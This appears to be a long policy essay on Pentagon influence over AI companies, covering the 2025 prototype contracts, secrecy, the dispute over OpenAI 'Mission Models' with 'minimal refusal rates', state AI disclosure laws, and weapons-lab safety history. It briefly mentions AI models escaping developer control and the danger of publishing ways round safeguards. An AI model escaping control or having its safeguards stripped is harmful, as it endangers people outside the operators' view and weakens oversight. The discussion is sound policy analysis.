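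Widder and colleagues also noticed a recurring argument, which they call the "one small problem" caveat. A funder praises a method's success and then asks for research to make it work in military conditions. In 2021, for example, a funder praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its success at chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on "problems of practical interest". This steers researchers effectively because they can keep the method they already like and change only the problem.

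Academic research also influenced the calls, where new techniques tended to appear shortly after they became popular in universities. In 2017 and 2018, call writers complained of the "crippling fragility" of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on which today's AI models depend, and several calls barred proposals that used it. The Pentagon came to accept deep learning from about 2020. The field had flourished in the meantime, which suggests that the Pentagon had much less control over AI than the Navy once had over oceanography. Widder and colleagues describe the relationship as "mutual enlistment", in which researchers take on military problems and the military adopts the researchers' favourite methods.

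Benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their systems, may give a funder more lasting influence. A benchmark can outlast the grant that paid for it, because researchers who never took the funder's money also compete on it. Widder and colleagues cite an earlier study of language-processing research, which two of them co-wrote. It found that the Pentagon's move from patient funding to regular measurement against benchmarks had affected the field's direction and culture.

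The main limitation of *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* is that it covers what the Pentagon asked for, not the research that followed. A scientist may write a paragraph about artillery in a proposal and then run the experiments she had already planned. Finding out whether the calls changed the research would require comparing them with successful and rejected proposals and with the resulting papers. Widder and colleagues also suggest examining the contracts awarded. The calls are good evidence that research labelled "basic" can have a military purpose, because the agencies state that purpose in them. They are weak evidence for the further claim that the label lets researchers avoid moral questions about weapons, because testing that would require asking researchers what they think.

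### The 2025 prototype agreements

Evidence of the AI companies' contract terms comes from more than 400 pages of documents on the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which The Intercept obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which helped with the case, has posted the documents online, many of them heavily redacted.

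The agreements' stated purpose is very broad. The companies are to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". When OpenAI announced its award in June 2025, a month before the others, its examples were health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence. The Pentagon's notice of the same award referred to "both warfighting and enterprise domains". OpenAI's examples may all be genuine, but a reader of its announcement would not have guessed that the Pentagon put warfighting first.

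With a purpose this broad, the test of relevance excludes almost nothing, so any steering has to happen later. Under all four agreements, the company and the Pentagon are to exchange information. The Intercept reported that the military may give the companies test datasets for its own uses of AI, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. The briefings are meant "to inform development / release of technologies". CDAO openly stated this aim when it announced that the partnerships would make the companies better able to understand and address national security needs.

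The test data could influence a company the way benchmarks influenced language research. Suppose a company receives a military test of how well a model summarises intelligence reports and adds it to the tests it runs on every new model. A drop in the score would then bother engineers who have never worked on the contract, and some would try to fix it. It is not publicly known whether any of the four companies has done this. A company could instead run the test only on the versions it builds for the military, which would leave its general research unaffected.

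The word "release" in the clause on briefings is just as important. After a briefing on what a hostile state could do with a new capability, a company might delay a model or restrict who can use it. It might equally release a model early because the military needs it. Delaying or restricting a model would count as safety work by most definitions, but in both cases the military would have influenced a decision that affects all the company's customers.

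The companies also agreed to comment on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting advanced AI, brief it on how their models perform, and predict where the technology is going. Google will also report on how adversaries use AI and hold seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy experts from all four companies will take part in tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. A company that helps write a customer's strategy for buying AI can steer the customer towards what it already makes. Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military uses of AI, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had seen the extent of the collaboration set out explicitly.

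One deliverable looks like AI safety work. The companies must provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting the dangers that upcoming models might pose. The stated purpose in the contracts is to help the Pentagon avoid surprises and reduce the risks. This is a reasonable request, since the companies know about their next models long before anyone else does. The work may also give a company's safety team a paying customer, which such teams seldom have.

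Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that the companies have a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have favoured risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. She would prefer independent assessments. Her objection about evidence is fair, but many AI researchers take seriously some of the risks she calls speculative, and any forecast of models that do not yet exist will be partly speculative. The conflict of interest is harder to answer, because the supplier is paid to assess the dangers of something it hopes to sell.

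The customer may also influence which risks the forecasters study. Anthropic said its part of the work was to anticipate and reduce "potential adversarial uses of AI" with defence experts. Enemies' use of AI is a more natural subject for the Pentagon to fund than harm it might itself do with AI. The Navy was similarly slow to fund research on what its sonar did to whales. The contract wording is broad enough to cover both subjects, so the balance depends on what the Pentagon requests and what the companies volunteer.

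Other deliverables concern the models directly. Anthropic said it would build prototypes fine-tuned (trained further) on Pentagon data. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that OpenAI's contract has a heading for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", and that one version defined these as having "minimal refusal rates". Both sides dismissed that version as a draft. The heading remains in the amendment of 27 February 2026, but the government has blacked out the text beneath it. It has also removed the descriptions of new deliverables in later versions of the agreements.

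The same amendment contains the clause on embedded engineers, who are to help military staff install and use OpenAI's system. They may work in combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". An engineer in such a post sees which tasks the model fails at and reports them to colleagues at the company, who will probably fix reported failures first. Software companies often send engineers to large customers for this reason. OpenAI has said that it keeps safety and alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, "in the loop". This could help them catch dangerous uses early, but it also takes time away from their other research.

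OpenAI has also agreed to join a working group that the Pentagon plans to set up with leaders of AI laboratories, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff. The group will discuss new AI capabilities, privacy and national security. The military can use these discussions to make its priorities known without paying the laboratories.

### Influence without financial dependence

The sums in these agreements are small for the companies. Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) compared the contract's $200 million ceiling with the $10 billion a year that OpenAI then claimed in revenue. The ceiling was 2% of one year's revenue, or about 1% a year over a two-year contract. Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast, gets 42% of its research funding from the Pentagon, according to Widder and colleagues.

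A ceiling is only the most that the Pentagon may spend. According to HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, the Pentagon had committed about $2 million under OpenAI's agreement by the end of March 2026, almost exactly the amount committed at the start. OpenAI's claimed revenue in June 2025 would have covered that in less than two hours. A one-year agreement with US Cyber Command in October 2025, for training on an AI platform, was worth $3.5 million. The public record may omit payments for classified work, but the recorded amounts are far too small to make OpenAI dependent on the Pentagon.

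These agreements may influence what the companies study even if the threat of losing the money has almost no effect, because a company that hopes to win more work has a reason to start on the customer's problems now. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) reported that the four companies would compete for task orders, the individual pieces of work under the agreements. OpenAI used its award to launch OpenAI for Government, an initiative to coordinate its public-sector work, and Breaking Defense took this as a sign that the company expected further contracts. The Pentagon has extended OpenAI's agreement by a year, to June 2027.

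This argument applies to any large customer. A bank that might buy a great deal of AI would also get a laboratory's attention, without being thought to control AI research. But the military can offer things that a bank cannot, such as secret information about threats and missions, and access to networks that few suppliers may use. Some researchers will find military problems interesting or important for their own sake, and the company might do some of the work for nothing, so money is a poor measure of the military's influence.

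A team that serves only government customers also depends on them to justify its budget and staff, even if the company as a whole does not depend on them. The team therefore has good reason to argue for military priorities when the company decides what to build next. Its influence depends on its size and on whether the chief executive listens to it, neither of which appears in a contract.

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 and keep its commercial customers, which is the best evidence that financial independence still helps a laboratory refuse terms. But it refused over how the Pentagon could use its models. Its public quarrel with the Pentagon was not about the clauses on briefings, test data and risk forecasting, which it had accepted the year before. A company with plenty of other income can reject a demand that it recognises as one. It is less likely to resist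 useful test data or an interesting briefing, because accepting them doesn't feel like a concession.

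## Secrecy and what a laboratory may disclose

Some briefings under the 2025 agreements between the Pentagon and the four AI companies take place in classified settings. A company cannot share what it learns in them with outsiders, even to explain a decision that the information influenced. A laboratory may also have other reasons for keeping quiet.

### Four kinds of secrecy

Suppose a company finds that its model often mistakes snow-covered lorries for rocket launchers. It might withhold some or all of the details for several reasons. The pictures may be classified images from a spy satellite, in which case an employee who publishes them risks prison. The contract may have a confidentiality clause that requires the military's consent before the company releases any test results, and breaking it risks a lawsuit or the loss of the contract. The company may want to keep its testing method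 from competitors as a trade secret. Or, even if nobody has forbidden publication, the researchers may censor themselves because a paper would annoy an important customer.

Who can end secrecy depends on its kind. Only the government can declassify information. The parties to a contract can agree to release its terms at any time. A company can publish its own trade secrets, and is sometimes legally required to. Self-censorship is the hardest to deal with, because it leaves no stamp or blacked-out page to show that anything is missing.

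Outsiders often cannot tell which kind of secrecy they are looking at. The Intercept reports that the government withheld descriptions of new work in the AI contracts, citing both military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. But OpenAI published the clauses on surveillance and autonomous weapons on 28 February 2026, the day after its deal for classified networks, and published new wording on surveillance two days later. The parties could evidently release contract language quickly when they wanted to, so a redacted page is weak evidence that disclosure would endanger anyone.

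AI companies were also becoming more secretive before they worked for the military. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report", published in March 2023, withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI still banned military use at the time, so a defence contract did not cause this secrecy.

### The rule for fundamental research

The main protection for open science in American universities is National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in September 1985. The government was trying to keep sensitive technology from potential adversaries, and scientists worried that this would stop them from exchanging ordinary research. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" (White House, 1985). If national security requires a restriction, the funding agency is supposed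 to classify the research, and to decide this before it awards the grant, so that scientists know from the start whether they can publish.

The government officially reaffirmed the directive in 2001 and 2010, according to COGR, an association of research universities. In principle the directive leaves no room for research that is unclassified but still restricted, but the government has a label for such material, "controlled unclassified information", which universities already apply to things like medical and student records. JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the government, considered whether the label should be extended to fundamental research. According to AIP, the American Institute of Physics, JASON found such labels too unwieldy for this purpose and warned that they could weaken American research.

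The directive is weaker than it sounds because it leaves in place any restrictions imposed by other laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading of the directive and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole for the administration.

The White House directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Research therefore qualifies for protection partly because it is already open, and a professor who lets a sponsor veto her papers can lose that status even if the sponsor never uses the veto. Stanford's *Fundamental Research* (2021), the university's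 guidance for its staff, explains that the directive was meant to keep such research free of "deemed export" rules, which treat telling a foreigner about a controlled technology as exporting it. Without the protection, she may need a licence to discuss her results with a foreign student.

Most of the work at AI companies falls outside the rule. It covers federally funded research, whereas the companies mostly spend their own money on products they intend to sell. The prototypes they build for the Pentagon count as development, which the definition excludes. According to a later JASON report, also described by AIP, advanced military technology increasingly starts in the civilian sector, so the gap in coverage has probably grown since 1985. The directive only limits what the government may restrict, and has never obliged a laboratory to publish anything.

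### What secrecy costs science

The Navy's seafloor data are an example of how classification can hold back a science. Plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's surface is made of slowly moving plates, depended heavily on evidence from the ocean floor, much of which the Navy paid for and classified. Watkins and Ohnesorge summarise Oreskes's argument that this secrecy hindered the theory's acceptance, because oceanographers who had seen the data could not discuss them with other scientists. Only American citizens could get clearance, so foreign geologists could not see the data at all.

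Oceanographers partly got round the problem by "degrading" the data, or publishing maps at a coarser resolution. Readers could see the general shape of the seafloor but not the measurements behind it. Such a map may persuade someone who already trusts its makers, but a sceptic cannot check it. The oceanographers disliked the arrangement enough to propose schemes for weighing the scientific benefits of declassification against the military benefits of secrecy.

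It is hard to say how many years the Navy's secrecy delayed the acceptance of continental drift. Most American geologists had rejected the idea in the 1920s, long before the Navy had the data, and they would probably have been slow to change their minds anyway. More broadly, Oreskes writes that when only a few people may see the data, questions may be left "not merely unanswered but also unaddressed". Other geologists won't ask for a measurement if they don't know it exists.

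The economist Daniel Gross measured the harm done by secrecy in another field, in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War the US patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at the end of the war, so Gross could see what later inventors did with ideas that had been hidden for a few years, and how the firms that had received orders behaved afterwards.

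He found that the policy seems to have kept sensitive technology out of public view. But it also held back later inventions that built on the hidden ones and made it harder for firms to bring products to market. Firms moved their patenting away from the fields in which they had received orders, and they did not simply return to those fields when the war ended.

The patent office chose inventions for their military value rather than at random, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some may have had few civilian uses, in which case later inventors would have ignored them even without a secrecy order. Others were among the most promising ideas of their day, and for these the orders did more harm than a comparison with ordinary patents would suggest. The shift by firms is the most worrying result for a modern laboratory, because it suggests that researchers may avoid a subject for years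 once they learn they might not be allowed to discuss it.

### The radiation experiments

Secrecy can also hide harm to people. In 1994, President Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate past experiments sponsored by the US government. Its 1995 report describes how doctors working with the atomic bomb programme injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients between 1945 and 1947. This was safety research that the programme needed, because knowing how much plutonium the body retains would help protect workers who handled it.

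The wartime secrecy had an obvious justification, since the bomb itself was secret. The committee concluded that officials later kept such experiments secret to protect the government from embarrassment and liability. Patients who did not know about the experiments could hardly complain or sue. In April 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission instructed that documents on human experiments should be classified if they "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits".

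Other cases are less clear. In December 1949 the Hanford plant in Washington State, which made plutonium for bombs, deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air. The Air Force wanted to practise detecting Soviet plutonium plants, so the secrecy had a real military purpose. But people living nearby learned of the release only in 1986. Even if the secrecy was justified at first, it lasted far longer than that purpose required.

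American rules now forbid officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. This is an improvement on 1947, but officials apply the rule to their own secrets, and outsiders who might object cannot see the documents. Military AI could present a similar problem. If tests showed that a targeting system was unreliable, the results might embarrass both the company that sold it and the department that bought it, and nobody else would be able to release them. With a commercial product, by contrast, customers and competitors usually have some reason to expose a fault.

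### When secrecy helps safety

Some safety findings are dangerous to publish. If a company discovers that its model can supply a missing step in making a nerve agent, a full account of the test would give that step to every reader. A detailed description of how to get round a model's safeguards is also dangerous until the company fixes them.

Access to cleared experts also lets AI companies run some tests that would otherwise be very difficult. Companies have trouble judging whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are correct, because the correct answers are classified. In 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile and employs people who know those answers. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the two had built software to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones,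 with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests.

This is a strong argument for access to secrets, but a weaker one for military contracts. The nuclear agency belongs to the Department of Energy and was helping to test a product that Anthropic sold to the public. A laboratory could do this kind of work without supplying the Pentagon.

Companies and governments also sometimes use the argument to justify more secrecy than it supports. It justifies hiding details that would help an attacker, but not the fact that a test took place or that the model failed it, and it has little bearing on contract terms. A laboratory could publish the general result and let independent reviewers with clearances check the details. The public would have to take something on trust, as with the oceanographers' coarse maps, but somebody outside the laboratory would have seen the evidence.

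Secrecy may also keep a laboratory from learning about its own failures. Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. According to The Intercept, he said he did not know. Google employees warned in a 2026 letter opposing classified work that harmful uses might happen without their knowledge, the Miami Herald reports. Trade secrecy could also leave the customer uninformed, if a company withheld test results that would have warned the Pentagon of a weakness. The company and the Pentagon might then each have too little information to find a fault that they could identify by sharing what they know.

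### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

A dispute over one phrase in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon shows how little an outsider can verify. In a contract version labelled P00003, the list of what OpenAI had to deliver defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when an AI model declines to do what a user asks, usually because the company trained it to.

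The Intercept, which obtained the document through a lawsuit, had asked the Pentagon only for final, executed contracts and not for drafts. Nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document signed by both sides on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version of P00003.

The Intercept asked whether the document containing the phrase was the final agreement, and the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon said it was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told it to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He promised a full account of the error but later stopped replying. After some days, the lawyer wrote that the document was not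 the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

OpenAI's spokesman said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the Pentagon had proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it when OpenAI objected. The Pentagon's spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". This is a narrower denial, because it would still be true if the two sides had signed a version with the phrase and later replaced it. Neither side provided the final text.

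OpenAI may well be telling the truth. Government offices do release the wrong files, and a company that flatly denied signing something would be taking a large risk if a signed copy existed. The paper of 6 February shows that the two sides agreed on some version of P00003, but not which one. But the lawyer's first answer was unambiguous, and the retraction came only after OpenAI had heard about the document. The Intercept is not neutral either, since it is suing OpenAI over copyright, as its article discloses. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, and it is still unclear whether OpenAI agreed.

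Even a signed copy would leave the meaning of the phrase uncertain. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thought it probably meant few or no safeguards. But a public chatbot might also decline legitimate requests, such as an intelligence analyst's request for a summary of a captured bomb-making manual. A model that stopped refusing only such requests would refuse less often and might be no more dangerous in that analyst's hands. OpenAI said in February that it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training, but this would still allow a model that refuses much less than the public one. To settle the matter, an outsider would need the list of requests that the model must still refuse and the results of tests on it, neither of which is public.

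Public spending records reveal little about prototype agreements like these. Poulson, who writes about military technology contracts, explains that they are exempt from disclosure on the government's main spending website because they fall outside the government's ordinary purchasing rules.

Congress has also had trouble getting details of the contracts. On 6 July 2026, about two months before The Intercept published them, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth about the eight companies whose agreements for classified networks the Pentagon had announced in May. Warren (2026) complained that the department had disclosed nothing about the contracts except that they allowed all "lawful operational use". The department had cited the number of users, more than 1.3 million of its employees, as evidence of success. She asked for the full contract language by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible,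 and asked whether every company had the same terms and whether OpenAI's had changed between February and May.

Warren asked for any changes that either side had proposed during the negotiations. If OpenAI's account is right, a full answer would have had to include the Pentagon's proposal, even though she did not mention refusal rates. A single senator cannot force the department to hand over such papers.

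### State disclosure laws and government-only models

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to publish safety information. Neither law exempts models made only for the government, but both let a company omit much of what an outsider would want to know about such models.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Further training counts towards the total, so a military version made from a covered model is also covered. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A company "deploys" a model when it lets a third party use it, change it, copy it or build it into another program. The law doesn't limit third parties to private customers,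 so on a plain reading they include the Pentagon.

A company could try to avoid this by using an exception for models it provides mainly for development or evaluation. The exception might cover an early prototype that military staff are only testing, but it would be hard to apply to a model they use every day on a classified network. The company also has some say over what counts as a substantial modification, because the law lets it describe in its own safety framework how it decides.

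Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must summarise their assessments of "catastrophic risk" in the report. This is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. But the definition leaves out risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government". An analysis by a committee of the California State Assembly lists this exemption among the amendments to the bill, so legislators added it deliberately. A company could therefore assess the risk that terrorists misuse its model and leave out the risk that a lawful military operation goes badly wrong because of the model.

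If a model escapes human control during a lawful government operation, the law does not settle whether the resulting risk comes "from" the lawful activity. The government did not intend the model's behaviour, so a court might have to decide.

The duty to report accidents is somewhat stronger. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works) both count as "critical safety incidents" if they cause death or injury. Neither definition depends on the term "catastrophic risk", so the federal exemption does not apply to them. But a company can report only what it knows, and federal law would still stop it from giving classified details to state officials without clearance.

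SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect national security or trade secrets, although they must describe and justify the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. The law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a contract only forbids a company to describe its military customer's missions, the company can still publish a report that omits them. But if the contract forbids it to reveal that a model exists, the company cannot obey both the contract and the law, so the law does not apply. The company and the Pentagon can therefore keep a model's existence secret by agreeing to such a clause, and the public may never see the contract.

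New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the law firm Morrison Foerster writes that the two states define catastrophic risk in the same way and require the same reports when a company deploys a model. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

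Unlike California's act, the Assembly's text of the amendment to the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes no exception for federal contracts. An ordinary confidentiality term would therefore be a weaker reason for withholding information in New York than in California, though federal classification law would still override the act. New York's law also covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It would not cover a model that a company built in California and ran in a military data centre in Virginia.

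Neither law would have resolved the dispute over OpenAI's Mission Models. Both require a developer to publish a model's intended uses and any "generally applicable" restrictions on those uses, but a special arrangement with one customer is arguably not generally applicable. The laws also don't require a developer to publish how often its model refuses requests.

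## What "safety" means in defence work, and whether the military lowers or raises it

An AI model that keeps refusing requests is unreliable for an intelligence analyst, but some of those refusals could protect people her unit might otherwise bomb by mistake. An engineer who made the model safer for the analyst by reducing refusals might make it more dangerous for those people.

Safety in defence work can mean at least three things. One is reliability for the military user, who needs a rifle that fires or an accurate translation. Another is protecting staff and neighbours from the laboratory or plant, which may handle plutonium or explosives. A third is protecting outsiders from the finished system, including people whom a weapon might wrongly strike.

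An organisation can do well on one kind of safety and badly on another. The plutonium injections of the 1940s helped protect bomb workers but endangered hospital patients. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes an Israeli military algorithm that used data from nearby phone towers to predict how many civilians an attack might affect. The algorithm didn't account for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Such software could run without faults for its operators and endanger nobody who worked on it, while undercounting the people an attack might kill.

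Whether the military lowers safety therefore depends on whose safety one means. Most of the historical evidence is about staff and neighbours.

### The weapons plants and laboratories

Rocky Flats, a plant outside Denver that processed plutonium and made parts for nuclear weapons from 1952 to 1989, strongly supports the view that defence work weakens safety culture. A fire there in 1957 released plutonium, but nobody told the public or the state government. Albright and O'Neill, in *The Lessons of Nuclear Secrecy at Rocky Flats*, write that secrecy and an overemphasis on production led the plant to ignore what it could have learned about plutonium fires. A worse fire followed in 1969. The next year, an Air Force general told Congress that if the fire had been a little bigger, the firemen might not have contained it and hundreds of square miles could have needed cleaning up.

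After the 1969 fire, the official in charge of planning for nuclear emergencies told investigators that the plant needed no plan for damage beyond its fence. He said that serious contamination outside was impossible, and that if it were possible, the plant should not be where it was.

Secrecy made the production pressure worse. For much of its history, the Rocky Flats plant disregarded many of the Atomic Energy Commission's fire standards, and people in Denver could hardly object when the government would not even confirm that the plant handled plutonium. The companies that ran it also had little to lose, because the government protected them from most financial risks (Buffer, *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"*, 2003). GAO, Congress's auditor, summarised the plant's main safety problems in *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1988), but nuclear work stopped only in 1989, after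 the FBI raided the plant.

A ten-year study for Colorado's health department found that the plutonium releases had done the people of Denver little harm, though it did not cover the plant's workers. The finding is better evidence about damage than about the plant's safety culture, because it was largely the firemen who protected the city in 1969.

It is harder to show that the military purpose was to blame. Commercial nuclear plants had an outside regulator, while the Energy Department, which took over the weapons plants in 1977, largely regulated itself. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Workers' Lives Imperiled, House Panel Says*, critics complained in 1987 that the department allowed shortcuts forbidden at commercial plants. Self-regulation alone could explain the difference, and Soviet civilian reactors had a similar problem. But the department had been left to regulate itself largely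 because of the Cold War.

In 1989 the new energy secretary, retired admiral James Watkins, set out to change this. He asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates ordinary American workplaces, to examine his department's contractors. OSHA's *Evaluation of the U.S. Department of Energy's Occupational Safety and Health Program* (1990) found that pressure to get the job done often overrode safety concerns. Some contractors kept their reported injury rates artificially low by breaking record-keeping rules. The department sometimes sent workers' complaints back to their employers for a first evaluation.

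Yet OSHA also ranked the contractors as "average" among the industries of their size that it inspected. That ranking is hard to reconcile with the view that weapons work is uniquely careless, or with the evaluation's own claim that a significant safety gap had opened between the department's contractors and the rest of American industry. An average record may still be too poor for people who handle plutonium, where a single accident can do far more harm than one in an ordinary factory.

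Watkins also sent inspectors, known as Tiger Teams, to 35 of the department's sites. The Department of Energy's *Tiger Team Assessments Seventeen through Thirty-Five* (1992) covers the last 19, including the weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia and civilian ones for particle physics and renewable energy. The teams found much the same faults in both kinds of laboratory: missing written procedures, weak audits and managers who had not fully accepted that safety now came first. They recorded 19 key findings about management at Argonne, a largely civilian laboratory, and four at Los Alamos. The department warned against comparing such counts, because a single finding that a site had no safety programme could be more serious than three about gaps in an existing one. Still, if weapons work were the main cause of poor safety, the civilian laboratories should have looked clearly better,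 and they did not, though they may have picked up the habits of a department built around weapons.

### The Los Alamos shutdowns

On 16 July 2004 the director of Los Alamos stopped almost all work there, after a laser partially blinded a student and two classified computer disks went missing. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that staff had ignored procedures in both cases and, according to laboratory officials, tried to cover it up. Teams of employees then identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, and had to resolve over 400 of them before the affected work could restart. The riskiest work did not fully resume until 2005. The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million, and its supervising government agency estimated it at no more than $370 million. GAO could not determine the true cost because nobody had recorded how staff spent their time.

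Many staff thought the shutdown was an overreaction. Holian (2004), in *Is There Really a Cowboy Culture of Arrogance at Los Alamos?*, pointed out that since 2000 the laboratory had reported fewer injuries per worker than comparable laboratories, and fewer than the chemical company DuPont, a recognised leader in industrial safety. Holian had worked at Los Alamos for 32 years and was defending his colleagues, but his figures are a fair test of whether its scientists were reckless. They are a much poorer test of the risk of a plutonium accident, because most recorded injuries are minor. Fourteen years earlier, OSHA had also found that contractors under pressure to show low injury rates might fail to record injuries.

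The 2004 shutdown also mixed a security problem, missing disks that could expose secrets, with a safety problem, a badly aimed laser that could injure people. A laboratory can be strict about one and lax about the other. Holian noted that the missing disks were probably just an inventory mistake.

The next shutdown was plainly about physical danger. In August 2011 technicians at Los Alamos placed eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. A few more rods nearby could have started a chain reaction and killed everyone in the room. The Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll* (2017) reports that a supervisor noticed and had a technician move the rods apart, although the rules required everyone to leave at once. Nearly all the engineers responsible for preventing such accidents then quit, frustrated by sloppy work and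 by managers who, in their view, put profit first. Officials in Washington noticed the departures, and the laboratory's director halted the work on 27 June 2013, a date given in the Department of Energy's *Review of the Plutonium Facility Restart of Fissile Material Operations* (2016). Parts of the building stayed closed for nearly four years.

By then a group of three private firms and the University of California ran the laboratory, and the government paid them bonuses for meeting production goals. It also offered a bonus for basic safety, but a former safety engineer thought nobody should need extra pay to meet a minimum standard. In August 2015 the government threatened to fine the contractors more than $500,000 for failing to correct the problems, then dropped the fine.

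The shutdown also hurt the weapons programme. The building was the only place where scientists could take apart the plutonium cores of existing warheads to check that they still worked, and the closure blocked those tests. Managers had neglected staff safety to increase production, but this eventually lowered output and left the military less certain of the weapons it already had.

In 2016 Los Alamos broke the industry's rules on preventing chain reactions three times as often as all 23 other nuclear sites under the same government department put together. Many of those sites also did weapons work, which suggests that military customers do not inevitably ruin a laboratory's safety culture.

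### SUBSAFE

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best evidence that a military can raise safety. It began after the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy thought a pipe joint had failed, letting seawater flood the engine room. On this account, spray short-circuited the electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor, and ice probably blocked the air pipes that should have emptied the ballast tanks.

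The Thresher had about 3,000 joints of this kind. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors checked 145 of them with a new ultrasonic test, on condition that this did not delay the ship. Of those, 14% were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were. The Navy had therefore put its schedule ahead of safety, much as Rocky Flats did.

Some experts doubt this explanation. According to *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* (Cox, 2018), they argue that a leak at such a depth would have been loud enough to show up on recordings of the sinking, but none did. The Navy may have based its safety programme on a mistaken account of the accident, though the joints needed fixing in any case.

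SUBSAFE started within two months of the sinking. Every year staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The programme covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it return to the surface. Everyone who works on those parts must sign a record of what they did, which the Navy keeps for the life of the submarine. If the record is missing, the Navy will not certify the submarine, however good the work was. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive a technical requirement, because that power belongs to a separate group of engineers. A third office audits them all.

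Even so, the programme weakened. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that staff had grown complacent after years of success and had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the independent audit office in 1985, more than twenty years after the Thresher sank. Sullivan credits its audits with helping to expose the decline.

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years, and only one in the following 40 years. But Cox's list for the earlier period includes at least five submarines that sank after collisions and another five that ran aground, which SUBSAFE does nothing to prevent. The rate had also fallen before the programme began. Cox lists three submarines in active service lost between the end of the Second World War and April 1963, including the Thresher, or about one every six years.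 At that rate the Navy would have lost six or seven more by 2003. It lost one, so SUBSAFE probably helped, but better navigation and newer submarines may account for part of the improvement.

The exception was the USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. The Navy had not certified it under SUBSAFE, and Sullivan said the evidence indicated that the programme would not have saved it. Sullivan's claim is stronger than the evidence allows, since according to Cox two investigations failed to establish why the submarine sank.

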